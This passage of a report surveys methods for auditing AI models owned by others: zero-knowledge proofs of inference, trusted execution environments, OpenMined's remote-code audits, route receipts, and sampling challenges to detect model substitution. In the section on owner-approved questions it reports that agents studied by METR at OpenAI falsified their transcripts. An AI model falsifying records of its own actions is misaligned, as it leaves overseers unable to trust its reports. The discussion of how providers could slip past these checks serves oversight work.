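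Sable is not zero-knowledge, however. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 would leak a closed model entirely. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only the next token after each passage. It also assumes the model always picks its most likely token, while chatbots usually pick at random among the likely ones.

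### Exact proofs of an approximate model

Models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can change slightly with the hardware or the number of requests run together. Exact proofs need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose a different most likely token from the original in 13.7 percent of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version differed from its original in 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

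These differences may not matter much for a test score. On two other models, Sable's version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on the multiple-choice test that Schnabl and colleagues used. But an auditor should ask for the same comparison on the test used in the audit, since a small average difference could hide a large one on a few dangerous questions.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this the more fundamental flaw of such proofs, because the model they cover "is not what runs". Song's alternative records the ordinary model's calculations as it answers, then proves that a random sample of them is correct within a permitted rounding error. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still be accepted every time. Lowering that limit from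 half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The method may be good enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, since the substitution would affect nearly all of the computation, but it is much less suitable for detecting one altered answer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* makes a similar trade-off. Its protocol checks only a path of neurons through the model and generates each piece of the proof in a fraction of a millisecond. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation for a sample of the model's layers and has been tested on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run.

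Zero-knowledge proofs also protect the auditor less than trusted execution environments do, because the developer has to run the model and so sees the auditor's questions. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own system, which proves each layer separately and links the layers with a hash chain, and suggests combining such proofs with other methods that hide the input. A trusted execution environment is currently the better choice for the secret biology test, but a zero-knowledge proof is better for a public test of a secret model because the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

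### What OpenMined's partners inspected

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data, has used a simpler approach at real companies. Its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains that the owner loads its data or model onto a server and gives the auditor a fake version in the same format. The auditor writes code using the fake version and submits it. If the owner approves the code, the server runs it on the real data or model, and the auditor receives only the result.

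Beers and Toner describe two deployments. In one of them, in 2023, outside researchers studied Dailymotion, a French video platform, through the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks in New Zealand. They wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured videos that were sexually or otherwise suggestive. Dailymotion uploaded data linking each video's title and tags to how much the algorithm recommended it. The researchers submitted their code and an explanation of their method, and Dailymotion approved both. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

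The researchers learned this without seeing the data, and the company avoided an extensive legal review. But the researchers relied on Dailymotion to upload all the relevant records. Beers and Toner say future versions could stop owners from deleting records or swapping models, which implies that current versions do not. The finding is therefore open to the same doubt as research on the data Facebook supplied to academics, although there is no sign that Dailymotion left anything out.

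In the second deployment, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) used a trusted execution environment to hide the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's model from the institute. Anthropic could still read the evaluation code. Both sides had to approve the computations, and the environment produced certificates that it had run only the approved code. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

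The trial was a rehearsal using GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and questions from a public data set, so neither side had a real secret at stake. It showed that a company and a government could agree on rules and enforce them with software, but it provided no evidence about the safety of Anthropic's own models. Beers and Toner concede that the largest models would require significant engineering work, but they consider the basic research problems solved.

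They conclude that owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That is fair for a question like the one about Dailymotion, where a few totals from the owner's records are enough, but it goes too far for an investigation that requires access to a frontier model's internals or conversations with staff.

### Records that mark what they leave out

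A complete log may contain details that its owner has good reason to hide from some readers. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes that AI services produce a "route receipt" for each answer. It would record which version of the model answered, whether the service switched to a backup, which tools it used, and whether a safety measure changed the response. The receipt must also list redactions, so a provider that hides a value, such as the exact safety category, has to mark it as redacted and give the reason.

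The public would see only short labels, such as "fallback occurred". Developers and administrators would see more, and auditors would see the most complete version, including the reasons for each redaction. All three versions would come from the same record, so an auditor could check whether the public version was fair.

This is stricter than the redaction clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws, which let a developer explain less about a redaction when a full explanation would reveal the secret. A receipt can be stricter because its fields are standard. Everyone already knows an answer came from some version of a model, so marking the version as redacted reveals little.

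A provider could make redactions easier to check by using cryptographic commitments. It would add a random number to each field, hash each field separately, and put the hashes in a chained log. It could then remove a value from the public receipt and leave the hash. An auditor who later received the value and its random number could confirm that the provider hadn't changed the value.

The receipts still depend on the honesty of the provider, which could leave the redaction field empty after removing something, or record the wrong model. Even when the field shows that something is missing and why, someone still has to judge whether it matters, as METR did for Anthropic's reports. Schmalbach's proposal is a design with an invented example, and Schmalbach has not measured how it would work in practice. Several of the eight services and software packages Schmalbach surveyed in April 2026 already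 reported details such as the level of service or the model that answered, but none combined them in a full record for each answer.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

In an example invented by Schmalbach, a legal company tests a model under a name ending in "latest". The provider later points that name to a new version that summarises contracts differently, so the company's customers start receiving answers from a model the company never tested. An audit can fail in the same way without anyone intending to deceive. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, because evaluation results may not apply to a modified version.

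A proof about a test shows only that a model with a certain hash got a certain score, not that users are getting answers from that model. South and colleagues propose letting users or auditors challenge the owner later. Given an input and the answer a user received, the owner must prove that the tested weights produce that answer or fail the challenge.

Auditors can keep the cost of proofs down by challenging a random sample of answers. If a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 5 percent of its answers and an auditor challenges 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one answer from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. Proving 60 answers is affordable even at 95 times the normal cost. But the company must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose, and the auditor must draw them from real traffic, not from a list the company prepared.

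The challenge is harder to run when a chatbot picks its words at random, because an honest company might get a different answer the second time. Sable deals with this by fixing the random choices with a number that depends partly on the client. The whole-number version of the model causes a similar problem, because an honest company that serves the ordinary version may be unable to prove an answer when the two versions disagree. South and colleagues allow for small differences in accuracy, but a looser test also makes it easier for a dishonest company to cheat.

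The weights are also only part of what people use. A developer could change the system prompt or remove a safety filter and still prove that it runs the tested weights, because their hash would stay the same. Song's design also includes commitments to hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words. An auditor who tests a chatbot with its filters on should ask for a commitment to the filters too.

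### Questions the owner has to approve

These methods work best when the auditor knows exactly what to ask. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor receives one overall score. An auditor who learned that 2.4 percent of the answers were toxic could read those answers only by writing a new test that releases them and getting the developer to accept it. Investigating an incident usually depends on following up what the last answer revealed. METR's team at OpenAI did not discover until its third visit that agents had falsified their transcripts, and a test written in advance probably would not have checked for that.

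OpenMined designed its system partly to solve this problem. It criticises ordinary interfaces for limiting researchers to questions the owner's engineers anticipated, so its system lets auditors write any code they like. This is an improvement, but auditors still write the code while looking at fake data, which can show them which columns exist but not the odd entry that would make an investigator suspicious.

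The owner also has to approve the code. In every OpenMined deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could reject any question. An owner that knows where its problems are could approve harmless questions and reject any that would expose those problems, so the published results would be accurate but incomplete. OpenMined is developing ways for researchers to keep their code private, which would make it harder for owners to reject questions selectively. But an owner may reasonably object to running code it can't read, because the code could be written to extract the weights or users' data.

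Beers and Toner mainly reply that the law should require access when owners refuse it. They cite a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to supply the data. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives national coordinators a similar role for large platforms. Under such a law, software like OpenMined's could address the owner's security objection, while someone else decided whether the question was legitimate.

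Even without a new law, auditors could keep a record of vetoes by entering each question in a hash-chained log before the owner sees it, and later adding the owner's decision and reason. They could then publish how many questions the owner refused, and the owner could not claim that nobody had asked.

### When the hardware itself fails

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Song objects that it shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys and software, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets indirectly. In 2025, De Meulemeester and colleagues published a physical attack that weakened the protection of a widely used type of trusted execution environment, including its attestation. Physical attacks matter for audits because the owner of the AI system may also control the computer, and the audit is supposed to work even if the owner is dishonest.

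Schnabl and colleagues, who cite this attack, reply that an attestation identifies the software the environment loaded, so people can stop accepting versions with known weaknesses. This helps with future audits, but it can't show whether someone exploited a weakness before anyone else discovered it. They also suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. A dishonest owner would then have to defeat every type of chip to make all the results agree. But each extra machine holds another copy of the weights and the questions, and a single compromised machine could leak both.

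An owner with very valuable weights might therefore accept only one machine, while a sceptical auditor would want several. The two could agree to run the secret test on one machine and repeat a public test, with a zero-knowledge proof, on the same committed weights. The proof would not confirm the secret test's score, but it would not depend on the chip. The auditor could also insist that a third party house the machine, so that the owner would find it harder to tamper with.
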